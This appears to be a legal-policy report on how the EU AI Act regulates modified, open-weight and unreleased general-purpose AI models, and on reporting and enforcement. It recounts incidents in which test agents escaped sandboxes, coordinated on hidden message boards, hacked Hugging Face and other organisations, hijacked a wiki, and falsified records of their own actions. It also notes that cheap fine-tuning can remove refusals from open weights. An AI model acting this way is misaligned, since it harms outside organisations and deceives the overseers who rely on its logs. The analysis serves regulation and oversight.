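A company that becomes the provider of an ordinary GPAI model by modifying it has fairly light duties. It must document its modification, summarise the data it added and apply a copyright policy to that data. If it is based outside the EU, it also needs a representative there.

The duties are much heavier if the original model carried systemic risk. The law then presumes that the modified model does too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the Article 55 duties. The Commission justifies this by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks.

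Few companies have been in this position. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that, in the draft guidelines, the AI Office assumed no existing modification would reach the systemic-risk threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". However, the guidelines predict that more companies will cross the threshold as they use more compute for modifications.

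The rule has an odd result for models just below 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a different company does the extra 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training on the earlier model, which was trained with 9 × 10^24. This is 22 per cent of the original compute, so under the one-third test the company is not a provider. The original lab's model is still below the threshold. Nobody therefore has systemic-risk duties for the improved model, although the original lab would have had them if it had done the same training itself.

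The guidelines do not cover civil liability. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a 2026 legal study by Hacker and Holweg, argues that a company which substantially modifies a model should count as its manufacturer under the revised Product Liability Directive and may be liable for defects. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write that directive into national law.

### How agents gain autonomy with little training

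The one-third rule assumes that a big change in a model takes a lot of compute, but for agents this is often wrong. The European Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. Suppose the software firm has the 400-billion-parameter model attempt a million tasks with tools such as a web browser, using 50,000 tokens per attempt. Generating the attempts and training on all of them would take about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.4 per cent of the original compute.

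The effect on autonomy could be large, because small gains in reliability compound over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time finishes about 8 per cent of 50-step tasks. If training raises its accuracy to 99 per cent per step, it finishes about 60 per cent. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent can't recover from them, so real gains will differ. Even so, a modest amount of training could turn an agent that needs constant supervision into one that can often work alone.

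Other improvements need no training. Better scaffolding can make an agent check its work and try again. If the agent has a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem and can recognise a correct answer, five independent attempts raise its chance to 67 per cent. Memory lets it reuse methods that worked on earlier tasks. An agent can also run for longer. At 10 million tokens per task, a million tasks would take the example model about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than 30 times the compute of the firm's fine-tuning but does not count as training compute.

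The rules for AI systems do not fill this gap. New tools, memory and scaffolding change only the system, which Nannini and colleagues treat as regulated separately from the model. The European Commission's FAQ states that, in principle, "the evolution of an AI system does not have legal implications". High-risk systems are an exception, because a substantial modification can require a new conformity assessment. A customer-service agent could therefore gain memory, access to payments and permission to work overnight without anyone having to reassess it under the Act.

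CERRE, a Brussels think tank, warns in *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) that compute thresholds "may quickly become a poor proxy for risk" as fine-tuning, distillation and small specialised models improve. Hacker and Holweg describe changes ranging from writing a better prompt to distilling a new model, and some of those that take the least compute can be dangerous. In one of their examples, an AI maintenance assistant looks up answers in a company's documents. If those documents are out of date, workers who follow its advice could be injured, even though nobody has trained the model further.

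They propose keeping a compute threshold but adding "consequence scanning", a check on whether the modification creates a new risk or worsens an existing one. The original provider would test the base model under general conditions, and the modifier would test its version in the setting where people will use it. Running the same inputs through the modified model and a saved copy of the base model could then show which company's work had caused a fault.

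### The case for a high threshold

A much lower compute threshold would be hard on small companies. If the threshold were 0.5 per cent of the original compute, the software firm's fine-tuning would make it the provider of a systemic-risk model. The firm would then need to assess CBRN and loss-of-control risks to sell a customer-service agent. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, noted that many EU businesses do not develop their own general-purpose models. Many adapt other companies' models instead, and a low threshold could bring very large numbers of them under rules meant for frontier labs.

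The Code's rules on realistic testing and safety margins also require the original lab to anticipate many of these changes, and the Code lists fine-tuning among the ways to draw out the model's abilities. If a few days of reinforcement learning would make the model good at long cyber operations, the lab should find this out before release. This makes sense because the lab knows the model better than its customers do and can test once for all of them.

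The Commission could also designate a modified model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities. This is a weaker solution, because the Commission must first learn about the change, and a modifier who stays below the one-third compute threshold has no duty to report it. The Commission could instead decide that a modification below the threshold was significant, since the threshold is only indicative, but a company that had relied on the published figure would then have reason to complain.

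The high compute threshold is reasonable for ordinary fine-tuning, but it fits agents poorly when a modifier finds an improvement that the lab did not foresee and that takes little compute. A risk check like the one Hacker and Holweg propose would handle such cases better than a lower threshold. The check would have to be short, because every modifier would need to do it. Hacker and Holweg also suggest simpler compliance for small firms.

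### When anyone can download the weights

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download. If a lab offers its model only through an API, it can withdraw a dangerous version in minutes. Once it has published the weights, it can only stop offering new downloads. The AI Office can demand a recall, but neither it nor the lab can delete the copies on other people's computers.

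Modifiers can also remove safeguards from those copies. Fine-tuning the 400-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens would take 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of the original compute. If that were enough to stop the model from refusing harmful requests, it could change the systemic risk considerably, but the modifier would still be far below the one-third threshold. The Commission's compute indicator is supposed to show whether a modification makes a significant change, and it is least reliable in cases like this.

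Samwald and colleagues therefore put most of the burden on the period before release. The lab's safeguards must withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, given how it plans to distribute the model. The Code lists holding back the weights at first as one option. After publication, the lab can watch software repositories and public forums for signs of misuse, but it can't see what people do with private copies. CERRE notes that platforms that host many models could be important for monitoring risks and sharing information, but that the Act "barely contemplates" them.

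### How far the open-source exemption goes

The Act exempts providers of open-source GPAI models from three duties, provided that the model does not carry systemic risk.

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Exempt | Applies |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Applies |
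| EU representative, for providers based elsewhere | Exempt | Applies |
| Copyright policy | Applies | Applies |
| Public summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |
| Article 55 duties on systemic risk | Do not apply | Apply |

A model is open-source only if its provider publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, and the licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. According to the European Commission, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires companies above a certain number of users to obtain another licence. A qualifying licence may require users to credit the developer, and it may include proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights.

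The provider also can't charge for the model. The Commission interprets charging broadly, so it counts offering the model only on a website that shows paid advertisements. Optional paid support is acceptable if the model remains freely available without it.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute it freely. Because of that date, DeepSeek has until August 2027 to meet any duties it has for the model. A company that significantly modifies such a model today can't rely on the same grace period, because on Clifford Chance's reading the rules already apply to its modification.

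Some developers may try to avoid the Act by excluding the EU when they release a model elsewhere. If the exclusion is clear and unequivocal, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the model's provider, even if it has not modified the model. If the model poses systemic risk, that company would also take on the Article 55 duties, despite having had no part in training it.

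## The Hugging Face breach: models that did harm while still in testing

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was still testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a second, unreleased model.

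The case raises the questions of whether the Act covers models that are still in testing and whether OpenAI had to report the breach to the AI Office. OpenAI's duties as a GPAI provider had applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, 12 days after the announcement.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It used a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code, or "flag", as proof. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity to estimate the models' maximum ability. The agents worked in a sandbox without direct internet access.

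A fuller account from August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), traces the problem back to training runs in May.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage; its repairs also wipe the agents' message board |
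| 8 July | Agents in the cyber tests rebuild the board and regain internet access |
| 10–12 July | Agents find exposed Hugging Face login details and break into the company's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its agents' activity, which it then connects to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its involvement public |

OpenAI admits that the managers who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the May observations were. They let the cyber tests resume without understanding that agents had been cooperating.

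Two staff from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks. They soon worked out how to produce the flags anyway, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how the flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

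METR also found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, agents falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. The investigation was limited because the team spent six days on site, concentrated on the week up to 13 July, and relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

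The model mainly responsible was an "internal-only research model prototype", according to OpenAI's technical report, and the company never intended to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller role. Its agents repeated one of the attacks and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control, hacked Hugging Face* (2026) described Sol as OpenAI's most powerful publicly available model at the time.

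### The exclusion for research and testing

Article 2(8) (reproduced by activeMind.legal) excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before they are "placed on the market or put into service". Such work must still comply with other EU law, and the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

Read literally, the exclusion covers OpenAI's test of the unreleased model, because the test was an internal evaluation and the model had not reached the market. The best argument against this reading is that the exclusion does not cover real-world testing, and the agents ended up acting on a real company's servers.

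However, the Act appears to use "testing in real-world conditions" for planned trials. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on medical AI, describes such testing as temporary, outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities. It also notes that the Act never defines "real-world conditions" in general terms, so a hospital system that processes live patient data without showing doctors its results might count. OpenAI's test fits less well because it was supposed to stay in a sandbox.

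Another objection to applying the limit to accidents is that the Act would have covered the test only once the agents reached Hugging Face, a few days after the test began on 8 July. By then, it would have been too late for OpenAI to carry out duties that should come before a test, such as assessing its risks. OpenAI could still have reported the incident, so the objection is weaker for the reporting duty.

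MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were debating whether the EU should update the Act to cover risks from technology still in testing. The debate centres on models that escape an environment meant to contain them.

### The Commission's whole-life-cycle reading

The European Commission takes the broader view that the duties on advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", as it told Soares for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026). In its view, OpenAI would have had to manage the risk of losing control of a model long before any release.

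Other parts of the Act support this reading. For example, the duty to notify the Commission can arise before training begins. Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks that come from developing a model, which would make little sense if the duty only began at release.

The Code of Practice is a further reason, because labs that follow it are meant to test dangerous abilities on versions with few safeguards. OpenAI was running a test of this kind. It would be strange for EU rules to encourage such tests but not cover any harm they cause.

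The opposing argument is based on the Act's origins in product law. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not yet agreed on how the AI Office may use its powers before a model's release. Gori described the Act as "product legislation" built around placing products on the market and putting them into service, so using the Office's powers on an unreleased model raises "complex interpretive questions".

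The definitions reinforce Gori's doubts. A provider of a GPAI model is someone who places it on the market, so an unreleased model may not have a provider. The definition of a GPAI model, shown on the EU AI Act's *Recital 100* page, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. An unreleased prototype may therefore fall outside the rules both because of how the lab is using it and because it doesn't count as a GPAI model.

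Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led its negotiations on the Act, believes the legal powers are sufficient. Benifei told Soares that the AI Office can obtain access to models, run independent evaluations, require mitigation, and restrict or recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market", but that it needs political backing, resources and technical expertise. The power to restrict or recall would not have helped with the model that did most of the damage, because it was never on that market and OpenAI had already deactivated it.

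Changes to how OpenAI runs its tests would have been more useful. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators should clarify which measures they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. The AI Office could order such measures for a model still in development only if the Commission's reading is right.

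The Commission's reading is convincing for a model that its developer plans to release, because the developer knows the duties will apply and can carry out many of them only in advance. The reading is much harder to apply to a prototype that will never leave the company, because no later release connects it to the EU market.

### Whether it matters that Sol was already released

Most of this difficulty does not arise for GPT-5.6 Sol. Article 2(8) covers testing before a model reaches the market, so it cannot cover a new test of a model already on the market. If OpenAI had made Sol available in the EU by July, as its public release suggests, the company was Sol's provider and the full duties applied.

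OpenAI could object that it had tested a different version, with reduced safeguards. That objection would be weak, because under the Commission's guidelines everything a provider builds from one large pre-training run counts as the same model, even with a filter removed.

The same rule could make the Act apply to the unreleased model. OpenAI described it as comparable in scale to Sol, and it went through its own reinforcement learning in May and June. If it started from the same pre-training run as a released model, the guidelines would treat the two as one model, and the Act would apply to both. If it came from a new run, it would be a separate model that had never reached the market, even though the effect on Hugging Face would have been the same.

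Sol's smaller role also limits the legal effect of its release. OpenAI would have to report Sol's part in the incident and the chain of events around it, and the AI Office would probably learn a good deal about the other model from that report. But it would be a stretch to say that Sol's release made every safety duty apply to a separate prototype. If OpenAI had tested the prototype alone, the AI Office would not have had even this indirect way to learn about it.

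### Models that companies keep for internal use

A lab can also use an unreleased model internally, for example to write software or analyse data. This could continue for months or years, and the model might be more capable than anything the lab sells. The Act covers in-house use through the term "putting into service", which applies to systems but not to models.

Recital 97 partly fills this gap. As reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, it exempts a company's own model from the model duties if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and the rights of individuals are not affected. However, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

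The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a question-and-answer document, reads this sentence strictly and limits the exemption for internal use to models that do not carry systemic risk. The Commission's later FAQ is broader in another way, counting internal use as placing a model on the market if the process is essential for a service to third parties or affects the rights of people in the EU.

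Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reaches a similar conclusion from Article 2(8). It reads the exclusion as covering the period before any deployment, internal or external. Training and experiments would be excluded, but the exclusion would end once the company started using the model for its own work. Apollo Research acknowledges some uncertainty about GPAI models.

The following table applies these readings to a systemic-risk model that a lab has not released.

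| What the lab does with the model | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Tests it before a planned release | Covered on the Commission's reading, but Article 2(8) points the other way |
| Tests it as a research prototype and then deletes it | Probably not covered, unless it shares its pre-training run with a released model |
| Uses it to run an essential part of a service sold in the EU | Covered, because the Commission treats this as placing on the market |
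| Uses it only for the company's own work | Covered if "always" in Recital 97 means what it appears to mean, but open to challenge |

The last case is the most important and the least certain. A recital helps courts interpret an article but can't create a duty that the articles don't contain. A lab could argue that Article 55 applies only to providers, that a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market, and that it hasn't done so. This argument is stronger if the lab trains and uses the model entirely in California, because the link to the EU is then weak.

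Labs might also describe much of their internal use as research. Recital 97 excludes models used before release for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, so regularly using a model for anything else could end that exemption. A separate recital excludes systems built and put into service solely for scientific research, but the Act still applies to any other system that researchers use. Using an ordinary coding agent to build the next model would therefore not be enough to exempt it from the Act.

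The Hugging Face breach resulted from an evaluation, so these rules on internal use don't settle that case. They would matter more if a similar agent caused harm while doing routine work inside a lab.

### What counts as a serious incident

If the Act applied, the next question is whether the breach was serious enough to report. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of systemic-risk models to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Providers report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

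Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that ..." one of several kinds of harm (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). An agent in a test environment can qualify as an AI system because it combines a model with tools and other software.

The Code bases its reporting deadlines on these kinds of harm and adds a category for cybersecurity breaches. The table applies both lists to the Hugging Face breach.

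| Type of harm | In Article 3(49)? | Code's deadline | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days | None known |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No | 5 days | The closest match |
| Death of a person | Yes | 10 days | None |
| Serious harm to a person's health | Yes | 15 days | None known |
| Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Yes | 15 days | Possible if the private data included personal data |
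| Serious harm to property or the environment | Yes | 15 days | Arguable, because of the compromised servers and the cost of repairs |

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July. If it learned of their involvement that day, the five-day deadline for a first report fell on 25 July. The first report can be incomplete. The provider then sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Staged reporting suits incidents involving agents. OpenAI published its full account more than a month after the discovery, and could not have explained the behaviour of 1,200 agents in five days.

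The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on what counts as a serious incident, but the draft covers only the reporting duty for high-risk systems under Article 73, not the one for models. The draft's interpretations could still influence how the AI Office reads the same definition, though they don't all support the same conclusion. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* notes that an indirect causal link is enough. For instance, an AI system's wrong medical analysis would count even if the harm followed only from a doctor's later decision. By the same logic, an agent that leaked passwords could cause a serious incident if a criminal later used them.

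The draft is narrower on fundamental rights. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, only significant interference with them on a large scale must be reported. OpenAI's agents took "limited private data", which might not reach that level.

Data-protection law has its own reporting duty, and HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) concludes that it applies to personal data breaches even when there is no human attacker. But these reports concern what happened to the data, so regulators would learn little from them about why the agents attacked.

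### Whether OpenAI had to report the breach

OpenAI did notify the EU. The disagreement is over whether the law required it to.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Both claims are plausible because this case had features that later ones may lack. One of the models was already public, the agents entered another company's live systems, and they took private data. A later incident might involve only an unreleased prototype, or agents that entered a network and left without taking or damaging anything. The lab could then have good grounds not to report it, even if it revealed the same failure of control.

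*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's analysis for the think tank CEP, takes the opposing view that the incident probably escapes the reporting duty, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before release and Article 55(1)(c) applies to models on the market. If so, OpenAI's report was voluntary. The argument is strong for the prototype but doesn't cover Sol's release.

A second objection is that the breach may not have caused the kind of harm that must be reported. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report it, because it caused no death, injury or disruption of critical infrastructure, and arguably no serious harm to property or infringement of fundamental rights. They add that the Commission has clarified that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but only in non-binding guidance.

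This second objection matters less in practice because OpenAI signed the Code. A signatory that ignored the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches would have trouble using the Code to show it complied with Article 55. A company that has not signed, such as Meta, could more easily rely on the Act's narrower wording.

OpenAI probably had to report the breach because of Sol's involvement and the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. This depends on the Commission's view that a serious cybersecurity breach can be a serious incident, which no court has confirmed.

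Companies may also report an incident when they doubt that they have to. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) argues this about a different event, in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Hennis finds no harm that clearly meets the definition of a serious incident, and notes that under the Code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A company that has just promised more openness may also prefer to report too much.

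Accounts conflict, however, on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* agrees with Hennis that the Commission confirmed a report in early September. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI did not report it. The Hugging Face notification is not in dispute.

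### The thresholds in California and New York

American state laws set a higher bar for reporting. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", which the two laws define identically, according to Arnold and Llerena. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if it does so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had hidden anything. METR's later finding of falsified transcripts makes deception easier to argue, but the catastrophic-risk condition is still hard to meet. GovAI's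 *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the breach did not reach the threshold. Fischer and Presta give the deadlines as 15 days in California, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and 72 hours in New York from the start of 2027. The EU definition is broader because it has no minimum number of victims or billion-dollar damage threshold, although it too depends mainly on harm that has already happened.

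### RubyGems and the incidents below the threshold

In an earlier incident, in May 2026, OpenAI's agents interacted with RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. OpenAI did not file a report, and the public learned of the incident in September from independent security researchers, who said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' allegation.

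A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal incident report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty to report "serious incidents" fairly narrowly. Soares says the Act required OpenAI to submit a report.

That conclusion seems too strong on the known facts. If OpenAI's account is right, nobody suffered any of the harms in Article 3(49). Even if the researchers are right, an attempt to exploit a flaw is reportable under that definition only if it leads to harm. But OpenAI makes the first assessment itself, using records that outsiders cannot see. Without the researchers, there might have been no public dispute about the threshold.

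Other developers have had similar accidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations in the summer. The AI Office later requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. According to Soares, the model had found information online and guessed credentials that it treated as within the scope of the test. Fischer and Presta add that an outside lab ran the test, and that Google told the public almost two months later, after a newspaper asked about it.

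The Code recognises "near misses", a category below serious incidents that does not appear in the Act. Hennis points out that a near miss can require a company to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model. Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own. RubyGems might be a near miss, in which case OpenAI would have to consider it in its own risk management but would not have to send the AI Office a separate incident report.

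GovAI, a research organisation, wants reporting laws to cover near misses as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases, which the EU rules do not require. Küsters proposes that the Commission use the Code or guidance to clarify how companies should report serious incidents from testing before release. He compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

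The main difficulty with reporting near misses is volume. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests alone, and if companies had to report every agent that tried something forbidden, the important cases would be hard to find. A narrower rule could require a report whenever an agent in testing gains unauthorised access to somebody else's system, whether or not the company plans to release the model. This would cover the Hugging Face, Anthropic and Gemini incidents without anyone first having to measure the harm. Whether it covered the RubyGems incident would depend on what the agents did there, so the AI Office would also need access to the logs.

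## The AI Office's first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, 22 days after its enforcement powers over GPAI providers took effect. In October, it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on other organisations. By 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company.

### The four powers

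The Act gives the Commission four main powers over providers of GPAI models, and the AI Office uses these powers on its behalf. They apply to any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | It must state its legal basis and purpose, and set a deadline |
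| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Before ordering risk reduction, it must have evaluated the model and found serious grounds for concern |
| 101 | Fine a provider | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

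The Commission would normally use these powers in the order of the table. If it suspected that a lab's agents could escape from their test environment, for example, it would first ask for the lab's security documents and logs. If these didn't show whether the agents could escape, it would consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and then test the model. If the tests revealed a serious systemic risk, it could require stronger containment or, in an extreme case, take the model off the market.

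Before each of these steps, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the lab. If the lab offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter.

The Commission can fine a company before this sequence ends. As Stan points out, it can do so if the company refuses a request for information. It can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or denying access to a model. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3 per cent limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a lab with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

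### What access to a model can include

The European Commission adopted detailed rules for evaluations and fines in July, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

These rules can give the Commission as much access to a model as the lab's own employees have, or more. The Commission can ask to use the model through an API, as a customer would, and can also ask for access to the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can inspect and change the state of the system while the model is running.

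This matters for agents because the public version of a model may behave differently from the version used inside the lab. OpenAI had switched off its cyber filters for the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. An evaluator with only ordinary API access would test the model with those filters on and could underestimate what it can do without them.

The Commission can also require a lab to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the lab could learn which tests they ran and prepare its next model for them. The access decision must specify the technical means and the deadline. It can also set a minimum speed for the model, so a lab can't obstruct an evaluation by providing a very slow connection.

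The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. When choosing them, it has to consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, and the provider under evaluation can object if it doubts their independence. This could narrow the choice considerably, because many people with the right skills have worked for or with the large labs.

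### From a request to a fine

Under the July rules, the Commission opens formal proceedings when it is considering a fine. It can request information, demand documents, evaluate a model and require changes without opening proceedings.

The provider then has several protections. The Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. After receiving the findings, the provider can also ask to see the Commission's file. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the full documents, but its own staff see versions without other companies' business secrets.

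The Commission has no deadline for finishing a case. It generally has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine, and each formal step, including a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts that period. The total can't exceed ten years, excluding time spent in court. A case could therefore last much longer than the commercial life of the model that prompted it.

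In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures before opening proceedings, based on an initial finding that a provider has broken the Act. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. This is a strong power to include in procedural rules, and a provider would probably challenge its first use in court.

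Timing could also complicate a fine over the Hugging Face breach, which happened about three weeks before the Commission's power to fine took effect on 2 August. OpenAI could argue that the Commission can't fine it for earlier conduct, even though the duties already applied. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found a failure that continued after that date, such as an inadequate risk assessment that the company was still using.

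### The August requests

The AI Office's first requests for information date from 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, an article for the privacy association IAPP. The AI Office titled them "Simple request for information", but Mätzler did not find them simple. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

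Mätzler, whose firm represents GPAI providers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The requests showed that the AI Office now expected companies to have already checked whether their models count as general-purpose or carry systemic risk, written their documentation, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply.

Borak (2026) reported for MLex that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. The Commission did not name them. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, later described the subjects as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The security questions covered whether labs run their models in environments the models can't break out of, the safeguard that had failed at OpenAI in July.

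The questions about external evaluation could be especially revealing. The Code lets a lab go without outside evaluators if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified. Answers from many labs could show how often they rely on this exception, which no single lab's report can show.

The AI Office sent separate requests about the training-content summaries that every GPAI provider must publish. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes an "avalanche" of requests related to copyright. Many more companies have copyright duties than systemic-risk duties, which helps explain how the total could exceed 30 even though Virkkunen said the safety requests went to providers of the most advanced models.

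The Commission did not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first recipients, but it confirmed that it had been in contact with both about cybersecurity, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, a Ukrainian news report. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that, according to Virkkunen, some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. A company missing from the August list could therefore have been under closer attention than those on it.

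The Commission has not announced any findings from the August requests. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. Most may never lead to one, since a regulator with new powers also needs to learn what normal practice looks like.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission took a harder tone on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for AI providers "to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

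dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that by 9 October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the cyberattacks. That date was 68 days after enforcement began and about three months after the Hugging Face breach. According to Constantin's account of a Euronews report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

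Uuk lists what the Commission wanted to know, citing the news outlet Rapporteur:

- how many incidents there had been;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response;
- whether new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The last question matters beyond the summer's incidents because the Code relies on labs to notice when a model becomes more dangerous. If monitoring is getting harder, a lab could follow all its procedures and still miss the change.

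The question about the EU may matter for the Commission's legal case. A systemic risk must be significant for the EU market, which would be easier to show for an attack on a European organisation than for one on a company elsewhere. The target's location would not settle whether the Act covers models in testing.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as "investigating" the two companies. That is fair in the everyday sense of the word, but the Commission had not opened proceedings that could lead to a fine.

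*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations into both companies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the investigations could open in December, though the decision could slip to January. They thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

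### Staff and outside experts

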